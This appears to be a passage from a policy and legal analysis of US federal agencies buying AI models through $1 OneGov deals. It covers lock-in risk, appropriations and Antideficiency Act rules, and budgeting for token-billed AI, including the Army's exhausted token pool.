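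An agency should therefore bargain before it adopts a tool. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote. The paper also found that the gap between promotional and later prices could be large, and that sellers mostly did not disclose their renewal terms. In August 2026, FedScoop compared Carahsoft's pages for the three largest offers. The page for Claude gave a deadline but did not indicate the later price.

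Tillipman proposes four main remedies. One is a binding price for the period after the promotion, agreed before the agency starts. This would protect the agency from a sudden increase, but a fixed price could become a bad deal if models get cheaper. A price cap would avoid that problem. Developers might refuse to combine a cap with a $1 offer, but the agency would then learn something useful about their plans.

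Another remedy is to keep pilots small. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made Claude available to its whole workforce in December 2025. A pilot with a few hundred volunteers in different offices could have taught the department most of what it needed to know, and would have been easier to stop. However, small pilots would conflict with the aims of GSA, which wanted to spread AI quickly and treats the number of employees with access as a measure of success.

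Agencies should also track their dependence. They could, for example, list the tasks that rely on one model and estimate how long it would take to move each to another. The work is dull, and an agency is unlikely to do it unless required to. Finally, Tillipman wants GSA to require companies seeking a OneGov deal to publish their renewal terms and later costs in a uniform format. This remedy would take the least work, since GSA already publishes a list of offers and their end dates.

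### GSA's answer

GSA officials never promised that the price would stay at a dollar. Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She also said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, which suggests that the year of low prices gave at least those agencies bargaining power. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said the deals had helped the agency "really prove value".

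Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected the trials to lead to better-informed prices. In December 2025 he told FedScoop that he didn't think renewals would cost a dollar, but that vendors could base a price on how much an agency had used the product and what serving it had cost. That would be better than guessing how many licenses to buy. But a vendor can also tell from usage records which agencies would have the most trouble leaving, and it has those records whether or not the agency studies them.

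Stanton argued at the August webinar that agencies lose leverage when they negotiate separately, and that OneGov gives them the buying power of the whole government. Tillipman thinks the government has already lost its leverage because of the discounts. They could both be right, because even a large customer bargains well only if it can credibly threaten to leave.

GSA also lengthened some deals beyond a year, partly to avoid "creep" after agencies had accepted short-term discounts, according to MeriTalk (2026). Longer terms give agencies more time to plan and budget, but also more time to form habits, so they mostly postpone the problem.

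The strongest point in GSA's favor is that it signed up several competitors. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, and some bought more than one product. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported that HHS introduced ChatGPT and added Claude a couple of months later. An agency like this may be able to drop a particular vendor fairly easily, even if giving up AI would be very hard. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organization had not approved, so if an agency withdrew AI entirely, employees might just use it without permission. Dependence on AI in general weakens the government's bargaining position much less than dependence on one company, as long as the competitors remain good substitutes.

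### What happened when agencies had to switch

The president's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products unintentionally tested how locked in agencies were. They depended on Claude to very different degrees. It was in a pilot at the Office of Personnel Management, according to Axios, but available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. The State Department said it was removing Claude immediately. One of its bureaus had placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic that same month, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

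HHS cut off employees' direct access to Claude within days, even though the president had allowed six months for a phase-out. It told them by email to move their work to the department's other approved tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had also built Claude into an internal assistant called Elsa. Gemini was already available in Elsa, so the agency planned to make it the primary model. Having a second model in place made the change quicker.

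Losing Claude still set some employees back. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an FDA employee who said there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work. The employee said staff had spent a year learning to write prompts for it, and that the decision would wipe out 18 months of effort. This is one anonymous opinion, given before the employee had used the replacement much, but it describes the kind of loss Tillipman had in mind, which would not appear on the department's invoices.

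By October, HHS was using Claude again. On October 19, with the dollar offer about to end, the department gave notice that it planned to make an award to Anthropic without competition to keep the service running. It said only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes Tillipman, who thought the notice looked like an admission of dependence and doubted that such general services justified skipping competition.

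The notice is the clearest evidence so far that a $1 deal led to lock-in. HHS defined its requirement as continuity of its existing Claude deployment, which no other company could provide. Seven months earlier, it had told employees to use ChatGPT and Gemini for the same work, so it could switch but apparently found switching difficult enough to avoid. HHS also revealed this publicly, including to Anthropic, while it still had to negotiate a price.

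The award may not be a sign of lasting dependence. HHS described it as limited and temporary, and planned to hold a competition for a purchase agreement with several AI companies. FedScoop could not tell which existing agreement the award would continue, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions. If the competition takes place soon and other companies win a substantial share of the work, the episode will look more like poor planning than dependence.

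### What the autumn 2026 renewals show so far

The renewals confirmed that the lowest prices were temporary. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) says agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing" while they waited for the new deals.

But judging by the new terms, the government seems to have kept some leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic still offer discounts, and neither requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can reduce its use or leave without penalty. The discounts are hard to judge without knowing what large private customers pay.

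Competition has also continued into the renewal period. An agency that doesn't want to pay for tokens can still buy from Google, xAI or Perplexity for less than a dollar, at least until early 2027.

The months before then could show how strong lock-in is. If many agencies move routine work such as summaries to Gemini, switching costs are probably low. If they keep paying for ChatGPT or Claude when a rival is nearly free, they may be locked in, or they may think the product is better. GSA could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the bills with its own test results for the same tasks. GSA has not published any of OpenAI's usage data, and no public source shows how many agencies have stayed, switched or stopped.

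## Whether agencies may lawfully accept free or one-dollar AI

An agency can almost certainly pay a dollar for AI lawfully, even if the developer loses money on the sale. Free AI is usually lawful too, provided a written agreement rules out later charges. The law is least settled when an employee starts a free trial. There appears to be no court ruling, GAO decision or Justice Department opinion on any of these arrangements for AI, and GAO dismissed the Ask Sage protests without deciding whether the dollar offers were legal. The best guidance comes from older disputes over stenographers, real estate brokers and conference planners.

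Congress controls agencies largely by controlling their money. If companies could give agencies anything, an agency could do work that Congress had refused to fund, or have the work done first and ask Congress to pay afterwards. Separate rules on free services, outside money and gifts guard against this. The FAR also addresses companies that bid below cost.

### The ban on voluntary services

Section 1342 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, part of the Antideficiency Act, bars federal employees from accepting "voluntary services" for the government, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. An employee who breaks the rule risks suspension without pay, dismissal, a fine or prison, according to GAO's overview, *Antideficiency Act*. The agency's head must also report the violation to the president and Congress immediately.

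Congress first passed the ban in 1884, when agencies were asking junior employees to "volunteer" for more overtime than the law allowed. The employees then claimed pay for it. The chairman of the House committee behind a 1906 version complained that once agencies had run up such bills, it was "very hard to refuse to allow them". GAO calls this a "coercive deficiency" in its legal manual, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006).

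Government lawyers have held since 1913 that the ban doesn't cover all unpaid work. The attorney general, considering that year whether a retired Army officer could run an Indian school without extra pay, distinguished voluntary services from gratuitous ones. A voluntary service is provided without an agreement with the government, so the provider may ask for money later. The ban doesn't apply to a gratuitous service, which both sides have agreed in advance is free. GAO and the Justice Department still follow this distinction. The department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 1982 that Congress wanted to prevent later claims and did not mean to deprive the government of "truly gratuitous services".

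The agency therefore needs the volunteer to state in writing, before starting work, that no payment is due and to waive any future claim. A waiver is invalid if a statute fixes the pay. Members of a national commission on marijuana gave up the $100 a day that the law granted them. One later asked for part of the money, and GAO decided in 1974 that the government had to pay. No statute sets the price of a chatbot, so a developer can waive payment without this problem.

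### GAO's opinions on no-cost contracts

A formal contract is the best record. Over the past century, GAO has reviewed many arrangements in which an agency received something without paying for it.

| Arrangement | What the agency received | Who was to pay the provider | GAO's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission stenographers, 1928 | Free transcripts of its hearings | Members of the public who bought copies | Lawful |
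| Proposed Army contract change, 1976 | Continued work after its money ran out | The Army, if Congress later gave it funds | "Of dubious validity at best" |
| Federal Communications Commission exhibit, 1984 | Free space and services at a trade show | Nobody, though the exhibit drew paying visitors | Lawful |
| GSA real estate brokers, 2003 and 2004 | Help in finding and negotiating leases | Landlords, through commissions | Lawful |
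| Small Business Administration lender reviews, 2004 | Help in overseeing lenders | Lenders, through fees that the agency imposed | Unlawful |
| Model contract for conference planning, 2007 | Planning and running of events | Attendees, exhibitors and sponsors | Lawful |

GAO's test requires that the government have no financial liability and that the provider not expect payment from it. GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007), opinion B-308968, found that the planner's model contract met both conditions because it put the government's liability at "zero". GAO's *General Services Administration and Real Estate Brokers' Commissions* (2004), opinion B-302811, found that the real estate brokers' arrangement also passed, since a broker "would have no claim against GSA" if a landlord failed to pay.

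GSA acknowledged that it would ultimately cover the brokers' commissions through its rent, but GAO still treated the arrangement as a no-cost contract. That helps the AI developers because it suggests that a deal can be lawful even if everyone expects the government to bear the cost later in some other way.

The comparison is imperfect because a broker earns its commission from a landlord, while a developer that gives away a year of AI hopes to earn the money back from the government. The Army's 1976 proposal shows how this could go wrong. The Army wanted contractors to keep working at their own risk while it asked Congress for more money, and both sides expected the contractors to be paid for that work eventually. A developer that gives away the first year and charges for the second is in a better position, because the second payment buys a second year of service. If the contract let the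 developer bill for the first year once the agency had funds, the arrangement would look much more like the Army's.

A contract also needs consideration, which means each side must give the other something of value. GAO's *General Services Administration* (2003), its first decision on the brokers, therefore calls the term "no cost contract" "somewhat of a misnomer". GSA gave its brokers the right to represent it, and a conference planner gets access to people who will pay fees. When an agency orders AI for a dollar, the dollar is its consideration. If the AI were completely free, the developer would have to get something else, perhaps feedback from employees or permission to name the agency as a customer, and it is an open question whether that would be enough.

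GAO has never said these contracts are a good idea. In 2007 it told agencies to choose the provider openly, look for conflicts of interest and consider the cost to the government as a whole. The last point applies to AI because a trial that saves one office money can commit several others to paying for renewals.

### Why a dollar differs from nothing

The FAR covers purchases that agencies make with appropriated funds. A true no-cost contract therefore falls outside it, as GAO's *No-Cost Contracts Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains. The Competition in Contracting Act still applied to no-cost contracts at civilian agencies, but not at military ones.

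An agency that pays even one dollar brings the purchase under the FAR, including its passage on below-cost offers. Paying nothing may mean fewer rules. This could be one reason to prefer a token price, though a one-dollar deal also gets better publicity than a free trial.

GSA uses no-cost orders on its schedule for event planning. GSA's *No-cost contracting guidance for conference, meeting, event and trade show planning services* defines the value of such an order as the total fees the contractor collects. A free AI license generates no fees, so under that method the order's value would be zero dollars, regardless of how many employees used it.

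### Whether free AI enlarges an appropriation

An agency augments its appropriation when it adds to its budget from outside sources without Congress's permission. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation. Section 3302(b) of title 31 requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, and section 1301(a) limits each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it. An agency therefore can't keep a company's donation and spend it on a project that Congress left out of the budget.

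Free AI enlarges an agency's budget in the everyday sense, because the agency can spend what it saves on something else. GSA had previously paid its brokers from its own appropriation, so their free work would likewise release money for other uses. GAO concluded in 2003 that this would not improperly augment GSA's appropriation, because GSA would receive services, not money. GAO had reasoned the same way about the free space at the trade show.

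GAO reached a different conclusion about the Small Business Administration because the agency owed its contractor money. The agency had no authority to charge lenders for the reviews, but it imposed a fee and told them to pay the contractor directly. If a lender hadn't paid, the contractor could have claimed the money from the agency. GAO concluded that the agency had shifted its own debt to the lenders.

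Under this approach, a developer can give an agency a discount but not money, and it shouldn't pay the salaries of the federal employees who install its product. In 1905 a meatpacking company offered to pay the government's inspectors, and the comptroller of the Treasury, who then ruled on such questions, rejected the offer under the ban on voluntary services. GAO has since treated similar cases as questions of augmentation.

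The distinction between money and services isn't perfectly clear. In 2003 GAO said only that "some of our cases" had drawn it. According to GAO's manual, a 1987 decision suggests that free work for federal agencies by people in a job program could have augmented appropriations if Congress hadn't authorized it. A critic could cite that decision against an AI tool that does work the agency would otherwise pay people to do. But the 2003 and 2004 opinions are closer to the AI offers, because they concern companies working under formal contracts.

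The problem is harder when a company offers free support for an activity on which Congress has not allowed the agency to spend money. In 2008 GAO said it had no case law on this. It thought a no-cost contract would not break the ban on voluntary services, but reminded agencies that they would still be receiving something. The problem may be smaller than it looks for AI, because federal employees would have to use the tool, and appropriated money pays for their time.

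Legal scholarship from 2026 treats private help to the government as a constitutional issue. During President Trump's second term, law firms provided free services to the Commerce Department, the administration apparently accepted a private donation for military pay during a shutdown, and the president sought private money for a White House ballroom. One argument is that Congress's authority over such help depends on the power involved. Under this argument, a president can issue vetoes and pardons alone, so he may accept free help with a pardon whatever Congress thinks. Enforcing laws and paying benefits depend on resources Congress provides, so Congress can limit outside help with them just as it limits spending, and its restrictions also cover donated resources once the president controls them.

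Most agency work depends on Congress. On this view, an agency couldn't use donated AI to run a program that Congress had told it to stop, but it could buy an ordinary chatbot at a very low price, because Congress lets agencies buy commercial software. The same scholarship calls for close scrutiny of free services that the government obtains by threatening a company with regulation. That concern would apply much more clearly to an AI developer that offered free access to settle a federal investigation than to one that wanted to win customers.

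### Gifts to an agency and gifts to its employees

An agency generally needs permission from Congress to accept a gift for its own use. Congress has allowed the Postal Service, among others, to accept gifts of both services and property. Another statute lets the Agency for International Development accept gifts of services. GAO interpreted that statute in 1978 to mean that the agency could take private services "either gratuitously or at a fraction of their value", according to GAO's manual.

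That phrase supports a fairly weak argument against the dollar offers. It likens a very cheap service to a gift, so an agency without authority to accept gifts might have no right to accept ChatGPT for a whole department for $1. But the 1978 case was about whether the agency could pay its own employees less than the law required, and GAO did not say that a low price turns a contract into a gift. A company that offers every agency the same price in the hope of later sales looks like a seller. Still, no authority has said how low a price can go before a sale becomes a gift.

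Ethics rules deal with gifts to individuals. The rewritten Part 3 of the FAR, in *FAR Overhaul*, generally bars government employees from accepting anything of monetary value from a company that does business with their agency or wants to. An account that an agency provides for official work usually isn't a personal gift, because it benefits the agency, but a free subscription for a contracting officer to use at home would be one. If a company gives an official a gift to win a contract, the government can end the contract and start proceedings to bar the company from future ones.

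### Service, good or license

The ban in section 1342 covers services but not property. In 2008 GAO said it had never decided a case about acquiring property through a no-cost contract. If AI access counts as property, the ban doesn't apply, but an agency may need authority to accept gifts of property.

Most frontier AI looks like a service, because the developer or a cloud company runs the model each time an employee asks a question. Officials told GAO that most of what agencies buy is ongoing access to AI rather than a separate software product, according to k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*. But contract language that GSA drafted in March 2026 would have companies license their systems to the government for the length of the contract, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained. One purchase can therefore include both a license and a service.

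Other offers are easier to classify. An agency that downloads Meta's Llama and runs it on its own computers gets a licensed copy of the software but no continuing work from Meta, so the offer is much closer to property than to a service. Engineers who train an agency's staff plainly provide a service. Microsoft similarly treated its consultants and its software separately in its 2021 offer.

No decision settles whether AI that a developer hosts counts as a service. The cautious choice is to treat it as one and sign an agreement that rules out payment. Such an agreement takes almost no effort and satisfies the ban on voluntary services if it applies.

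### Buying-in under the FAR

Section 3.501 of the FAR defines buying-in as offering a price below expected costs while planning to recover the loss from the government later, either by increasing the contract amount after the award or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

The rewritten Part 3 of the FAR repeats this definition word for word from the formal regulation, where it still appears as *3.501-1 Definition* (2026). The FAR Council posted the new part on September 11, 2025, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), and the Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) set January 15, 2026 as the department's start date for using it. The Council included Part 3 in its first package of formal proposals, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* (2026).

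Section 3.501 doesn't prohibit low offers or require a contracting officer to reject them. It requires the officer to take "appropriate action" to keep the company from recovering its losses through contract changes or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". That last condition makes the duty much weaker for AI. Cost analysis means examining what a seller spends, but commercial sellers are exempt from certifying their costs, so the officer will probably compare prices instead at most AI renewals.

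The more useful advice in *FAR Overhaul* is to get a price commitment for as much of the program as practical. An agency can ask for one price covering several years, or for options that set the price of later quantities in advance. Suppose one developer offers AI for $1 in the first year and $600,000 in each of the next two, while another charges $350,000 every year. The first offer costs about $150,000 more over the three years. For AI bought by the token, an option could cap the price per million tokens.

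It is hard to say whether the dollar deals were buying-in. A dollar was surely less than the cost of serving a large department, but whether a deal meets the definition also depends on what the developer expected. Expecting agencies to pay later isn't enough, because a fair renewal price wouldn't be artificially high. The token discounts that followed don't look like an attempt to overcharge, though that depends on the list prices.

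FedScoop reported that Tillipman cited the FAR's warning about below-cost entry prices and connected it with lock-in. The warning, in section 3.501, covers reduced competition and poor performance but doesn't mention lock-in. Her reading still makes sense, because lock-in would make early losses easier to recover.

The rule that prices must be fair and reasonable also doesn't forbid a one-dollar price, because its main purpose is to keep the government from paying too much. *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) notes that Ask Sage cited commercial prices of $20 to $35 per user per month. A price far below the market is a reason to ask about renewal and performance, but the officer may still accept it under section 3.501.

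### The rules applied to three offers

An order for ChatGPT at $1 through Carahsoft's schedule contract has a strong legal basis. The contract fixes the price, so neither OpenAI nor Carahsoft can later claim the full value of what employees used. The agency receives no money, and it pays the dollar from an appropriation available for software. The remaining argument, that the sale is really a gift, is weak. GSA was better placed than any single agency to follow the FAR's advice on buying-in, because it could have asked for a renewal price when it negotiated the offer.

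Suppose an agency already pays for office software and the seller adds an AI assistant free for a year. If the contracting officer writes the assistant into the contract at a price of zero, the seller has no basis for a later claim, and the agency's payments for the other software help supply the consideration. The FAR applies because the agency is spending appropriated money on the contract as a whole.

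The greater legal risk is that the assistant falls outside the scope of the original contract and so needs its own competition. Providing it for free doesn't remove that risk, at least for a civilian agency. If the seller also sends engineers to install the assistant, the agreement should state that their work is free too.

The riskiest arrangement is a free trial with no contract. For example, an analyst in a benefits office might use a work email address to sign up for a free month of a chatbot and start summarizing case files. The analyst probably has no authority to make an agreement for the government, so there may be no valid record that the service is free. The developer's standard terms might also turn the trial into a paid plan or make the user responsible for the developer's legal losses.

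An old decision offers some support for accepting free AI. In 1905 a company asked to install an appliance on Navy property as a trial, at its own expense. The comptroller of the Treasury allowed it because the company was serving itself by demonstrating something it wanted to sell, rather than providing a service "for the United States". The company had to agree to remove the appliance at its own cost if the Navy didn't buy it.

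That reasoning fits a short test of a chatbot on sample files quite well, but not six months of summarizing real cases, because by then the agency is getting its ordinary work done for free. An agency can avoid most of the risk with a brief agreement, signed by an official with authority, that sets an end date, rules out any charge and creates no duty to buy. Without such an agreement, the agency would rely heavily on the Navy decision, which nobody had cited in the century before GAO published its manual.

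## Budgeting for AI billed by use

An agency that ordered ChatGPT for $1 in 2025 knew the full cost in advance, but one that buys tokens learns the cost only after its employees have used them. It still has to commit a definite sum beforehand, usually from money that expires on September 30. If it commits too little, staff may lose the tool in the summer. If it commits too much, it generally can't spend the surplus on next year's tokens. And if it ends up owing more than it has, its officials may have broken the Antideficiency Act.

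### Committing the money

Under the recording statute, section 1501 of title 31, an agency must record the full amount of an obligation once it has a binding written agreement for specific goods or work. Congress passed the law because some agencies had stretched the idea of an obligation to make expiring money look committed. The description has to be specific. GAO's *Architect of the Capitol* (2026) notes that a 2004 Defense Department order for "equipment through the Pentagon IT Store" did not create an obligation, because nobody could tell which equipment the department wanted, while another that year for "XEROX 3400 Printers" did. By the same reasoning, an order for "$500,000 of AI" would be risky, but one that names the models, the rates and a maximum amount should be fine.

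GAO explains that the Antideficiency Act limits what officials can commit in two ways. Section 1341 prohibits them from committing more than an appropriation contains, or committing money before Congress has provided it. Section 1517 applies a similar limit to the portions in which OMB releases the money and to smaller amounts set by an agency's own regulations. An office can therefore break the law with an AI bill that its department could afford. Suppose the regulations give a regional office $50,000 for the quarter, and its software agents run up $80,000 over a long weekend. If the order requires the office to pay for all use, the office has violated the Act even if the department has millions in other accounts.

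An order can limit the government's liability to the amount obligated, so that the developer has to stop the service at that point or cover the excess cost itself. The OneGov token deals have no minimum purchase, but that does not cap the bill. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. A limit in the software helps, but the order should have one too, because an administrator can raise a software limit without asking the budget office.

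An agency that violates the Antideficiency Act may have to ask Congress for new money to pay what it owes, and OMB (2025) explains when this is required. GAO posts summaries of reported violations on its website, as in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026), so overspending on AI would probably become public.

### Which year pays for a token

The bona fide needs rule, in section 1502 of title 31, lets an agency use a year's appropriation only for that year's genuine needs. Which year a service counts toward depends largely on whether the work is severable, meaning it can be divided into parts that are useful on their own. A month of help-desk support is severable, and access to a chatbot almost certainly is too, since a summary written in May is useful whether or not the agency still has the chatbot in June.

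An agency normally pays for each year's severable services with that year's money. An exception in section 3902 of title 41 lets a civilian agency use the first year's money for a contract of up to 12 months that runs into the next fiscal year. A similar law covers the military, according to Wifcon's *Bona Fide Needs Rule*, which reprints GAO's guidance.

The service still has to begin before the money expires. The National Labor Relations Board used its fiscal year 2005 money for services that began in fiscal year 2006, and GAO decided in *National Labor Relations Board* (2006) that the board couldn't fix this by changing the dates in the contract. An agency with $300,000 left in late September can therefore use it to start a year of Claude on September 28, but not on October 5.

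GAO has been a little more flexible about subscriptions. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board* (2007) allowed the same board to renew five online databases in September because it needed them in place on October 1, the start of the new fiscal year. GAO decided that the board should have paid for other renewals with the new year's money. The decision would help an agency renewing a fixed set of chatbot seats more than one buying a large balance of tokens.

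A GAO decision on pandemic supplies may bear on whether an agency can stock up on tokens before its money expires. The Architect of the Capitol, the agency that maintains the Capitol complex, ordered nearly $4.6 million of masks, gloves, disinfectant wipes and COVID-19 tests in September 2023, three days before its money expired. All of them arrived in the next fiscal year. GAO approved the order because agencies may keep a reasonable stock of common supplies, and this agency needed an emergency reserve.

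The same argument is weak for tokens. The developer does no work until an employee sends a prompt, so tokens are more like a service, such as help-desk time, than a supply, such as gloves. GAO has also questioned buying supplies that might spoil before use, and prepaid AI credits can expire. But GAO does not appear to have ruled on tokens, and an agency with a lot of money left in September, when the fiscal year ends, might be tempted to use the argument.

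An agency can also sign a multiyear contract for up to five years of services under section 3903 of title 41, as GAO has confirmed. Five years would cover OpenAI's 27-month discount, but a multiyear contract looks like a poor way to buy tokens unless it lets the price fall. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price businesses paid OpenAI had fallen 38% since August 1, and the price they paid Anthropic had fallen 22%. Prices that year also jumped when each company launched a new model, then gradually fell back.

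### Late budgets, shutdowns and research money

When Congress fails to pass appropriations by October 1, as often happens, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies for weeks or months at roughly the previous year's rate. An agency that paid $1 for ChatGPT last year then has to find money for tokens elsewhere in that budget, and it may be able to commit funds for only a month or two of use at a time.

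If Congress passes neither, funding lapses and agencies must stop spending, with exceptions such as work that protects life and property, according to USAFacts' *Antideficiency Act definition*. A 12-month order paid for with last year's money can generally continue, because the agency has already committed the money. An agency that pays for tokens month by month from the new budget would have to cut off AI access for most employees.

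An AI agent scheduled to review files every night will keep running during a lapse in appropriations until somebody turns it off, even though furloughed employees have stopped sending prompts. Before a lapse, an agency needs a list of its agents and the people who can stop them.

The Defense Department also has to choose between research and operating money. Research money generally lasts two years and pays for developing and testing new things, while operating money generally lasts one year and pays for daily work. An engineer's use of a model is probably research if she is testing whether it can find flaws in a missile design, but probably not if she is asking it to summarize a meeting. When a prototype becomes an everyday tool, the department usually has to move its costs to the operating budget. This can make the tool harder to improve, because an office that buys licenses with operating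 money may be unable to pay the developer to fix the problems its staff discover.

### The cloud precedent

Committing money and paying it are separate steps. Under section 3324 of title 31, a payment under a contract "may not be more than the value of the service already provided" (Civic Source, *31 U.S.C. § 3324*). The FAR lists some advance payments that other laws allow, such as those for rent, tuition and subscriptions to publications (*32.404 Exclusions*). It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a publication.

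When agencies started buying cloud software, GSA's lawyers interpreted the 1823 rule against paying in advance as barring them from paying for a year's subscription upfront. As a result, sellers charged 10% to 20% more, and up to 25% more for certain services, according to Federal News Network's *Blame the lawyers if your agency is paying 10%-to-25% more* (2023). On a $1 million subscription, a 20% premium is $200,000 a year, a high price for protection against a large software company failing before the year ends. The people complaining included resellers, who benefit from early payment, so the actual premium may have been smaller.

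In March 2024 GSA told its contracting officers that paying upfront for cloud software doesn't count as an advance payment if the agency gets access when it pays, the price is fixed for a fixed term, and only the number of licenses can affect the cost.

Chatbot seats can meet these conditions, but tokens can't because their cost depends on use. GSA solved the problem for seats about two and a half years before OpenAI moved its government customers to paying by the token.

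Prepaid credits are a harder case because a seller could argue that the agency receives them as soon as it pays. But credits are useful only if the developer later provides a service, and the 1823 law was meant to stop the government from paying for services before it receives them. A safer method is to obligate the full amount at the start and pay each month for what employees have used. This gives the budget office the same certainty as prepaid credits, and the agency doesn't in effect lend the developer money.

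### Contract forms and who bears the risk

| Form | Who bears the risk of heavy use | If the money runs out in August |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price seats | Mostly the seller, though it may limit each user; the agency pays for idle seats | Access continues to the end of the term, because the agency has already committed the full price |
| Prepaid credits | The agency | Staff lose access or get a smaller allowance until the agency buys more |
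| Order with a hard cap | The agency loses service at the cap; the seller absorbs any use it allows beyond that | The seller stops unless a contracting officer adds money |
| Incremental funding | The agency, one installment at a time | The seller stops when the last installment is gone |
| Shared or working-capital fund | The fund at first, then the offices that repay it | The fund may be able to draw on other offices' payments; otherwise everyone cuts back |

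Seats are the easiest to budget for, and an agency whose employees all use AI moderately might reasonably prefer them. But seats may not cover agents. An order with a hard cap suits most token purchases better, if someone watches the balance and can add money quickly.

Incremental funding means committing the money in installments, such as one per quarter. It fits the way OMB releases money and is useful during a continuing resolution. But it creates more paperwork, and staff can lose access if an installment is late, even when the agency has enough money for the year.

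With a working-capital fund, a central office buys a service and charges other offices for their share. USAi's planned charges would divide the bill similarly. Sharing makes the total steadier, because one office's busy month may coincide with another's quiet one. But it also hides which office is responsible for the spending unless the central office measures use well. Bracken reported that Ryan Palmer at GSA is working to standardize the usage data that USAi collects.

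Agencies can't keep money available past its expiration by sending it to a shared fund. Shortly before its 2004 money expired, the Defense Department sent its Pentagon IT Store order to a fund run by the Interior Department. Defense didn't specify the equipment until the next fiscal year, so GAO decided that the order had to be charged to that year's money.

OpenAI also sells its discounted tokens through some cloud marketplaces, according to Will. An agency may therefore be able to charge AI to a cloud order that is already funded. But if AI and data storage share a balance, a month of heavy use by AI agents could exhaust the money meant for storage.

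If a capped order runs out of money in August, the agency can add any money it has left for the same purpose in the current year. It can't borrow from the budget that starts in October, and it shouldn't let the developer keep providing the service for free without a written agreement. It could also move staff to a cheaper product, but all current offers under a dollar are due to end by March 2027.

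### The Army's empty token pool

The Army offers the clearest federal example so far. In May 2025 it launched a workspace that gave employees several companies' models through Ask Sage, which also protested the dollar deals. The contract had a $49 million ceiling and a five-year ordering period. Employees got 30 free days. After that, they needed tokens from a limited central supply or had to ask their organizations to buy some, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025).

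A year later the Army announced unlimited tokens. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the pool of tokens had run out by mid-June 2026 and that an internal email confirmed limits were back. One employee told Wired that "the whole Army burned through the whole year of tokens" for one service. The Army had not decided what would happen after October.

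The published figures for the Army's AI tokens are confusing. TechRadar and Suhy (2026), in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, describe an annual pack of 100 million tokens and a monthly allowance of 200,000 per person, with automatic top-ups. At that rate, one pack would last about 42 people for a year, so either the Army had many packs or one of the figures is wrong. Suhy treats 100 million as the whole Army's allocation and contrasts it with the 20 billion tokens a day that the Defense Department reportedly used during its 38-day operation in Iran, but that comparison is probably badly off.

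But Suhy, the technology chief at a government contractor, is right about the larger problem. The Army reportedly sent emails encouraging people with unused tokens to use more, so it measured success by how fast it used up its tokens. When they ran out, it had no way to prioritize important work, and engineers at its research command faced the same limits as staff editing slides. Automatic top-ups made this worse because they stopped the monthly allowance from limiting use.

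Suhy sensibly recommends separate limits for different kinds of work, a protected reserve for emergencies and near-real-time usage data. Suhy also wants contracts to pay for outcomes rather than volume. That seems much harder for a general assistant, because the Army would struggle to define the outcome of a million summaries, emails and snippets of code.

Large companies have also been surprised by the cost of AI. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then reportedly capped each employee at $1,500 a month, according to Fortune (2026). The news site 404 Media obtained internal material from half a dozen companies that were limiting employees' use of AI. At one of them, spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

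Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person used about 280 billion of them, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. At $3 per million, that person's tokens would have cost $840,000. Some employees ran agents for hours just to climb an internal ranking, so these figures are a poor guide to normal work, but they show how high use can go when an employer rewards it and nobody sees the bill.

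GAO has found that federal officials struggle to understand AI costs. Gartner said vendors don't make clear how they calculate and bill for tokens, and Forrester warned that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost, as FedScoop reported. Cheaper tokens may not reduce costs much. The economist Torsten Slok argued in the June Fortune article that companies respond to lower prices by running more agents, so their total spending rises.

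### A token budget for 5,000 employees

Suppose an agency has 5,000 employees, of whom 4,800 use chat lightly and 200, or 4%, run coding agents. With the same invented list prices and patterns of use as before, a light user costs $15 a year and an agent user about $1,690. The agency gets OpenAI's 50% discount and commits $204,750 on October 1, exactly what it expects to spend. The last column assumes steady use throughout the year.

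| What happens | Light users | Agent users | Total for the year | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use is as expected | $36,000 | $168,750 | $204,750 | September 30 |
| Light users ask twice as many questions | $72,000 | $168,750 | $240,750 | Early August |
| 400 people run agents, not 200 | $34,500 | $337,500 | $372,000 | Mid-April |
| Agent users switch to a model that costs twice as much | $36,000 | $337,500 | $373,500 | Mid-April |
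| 20 of the agent users spend $1,500 a month each | $36,000 | $511,875 | $547,875 | Mid-February |

Even in the expected case, 4% of the employees account for 82% of the bill. In the last case, 20 people, fewer than one in 200, account for about two-thirds of it. Misjudging how much those 20 people use could put the agency further off its budget than a very bad estimate of chat use by the 4,800 employees outside the 4%.

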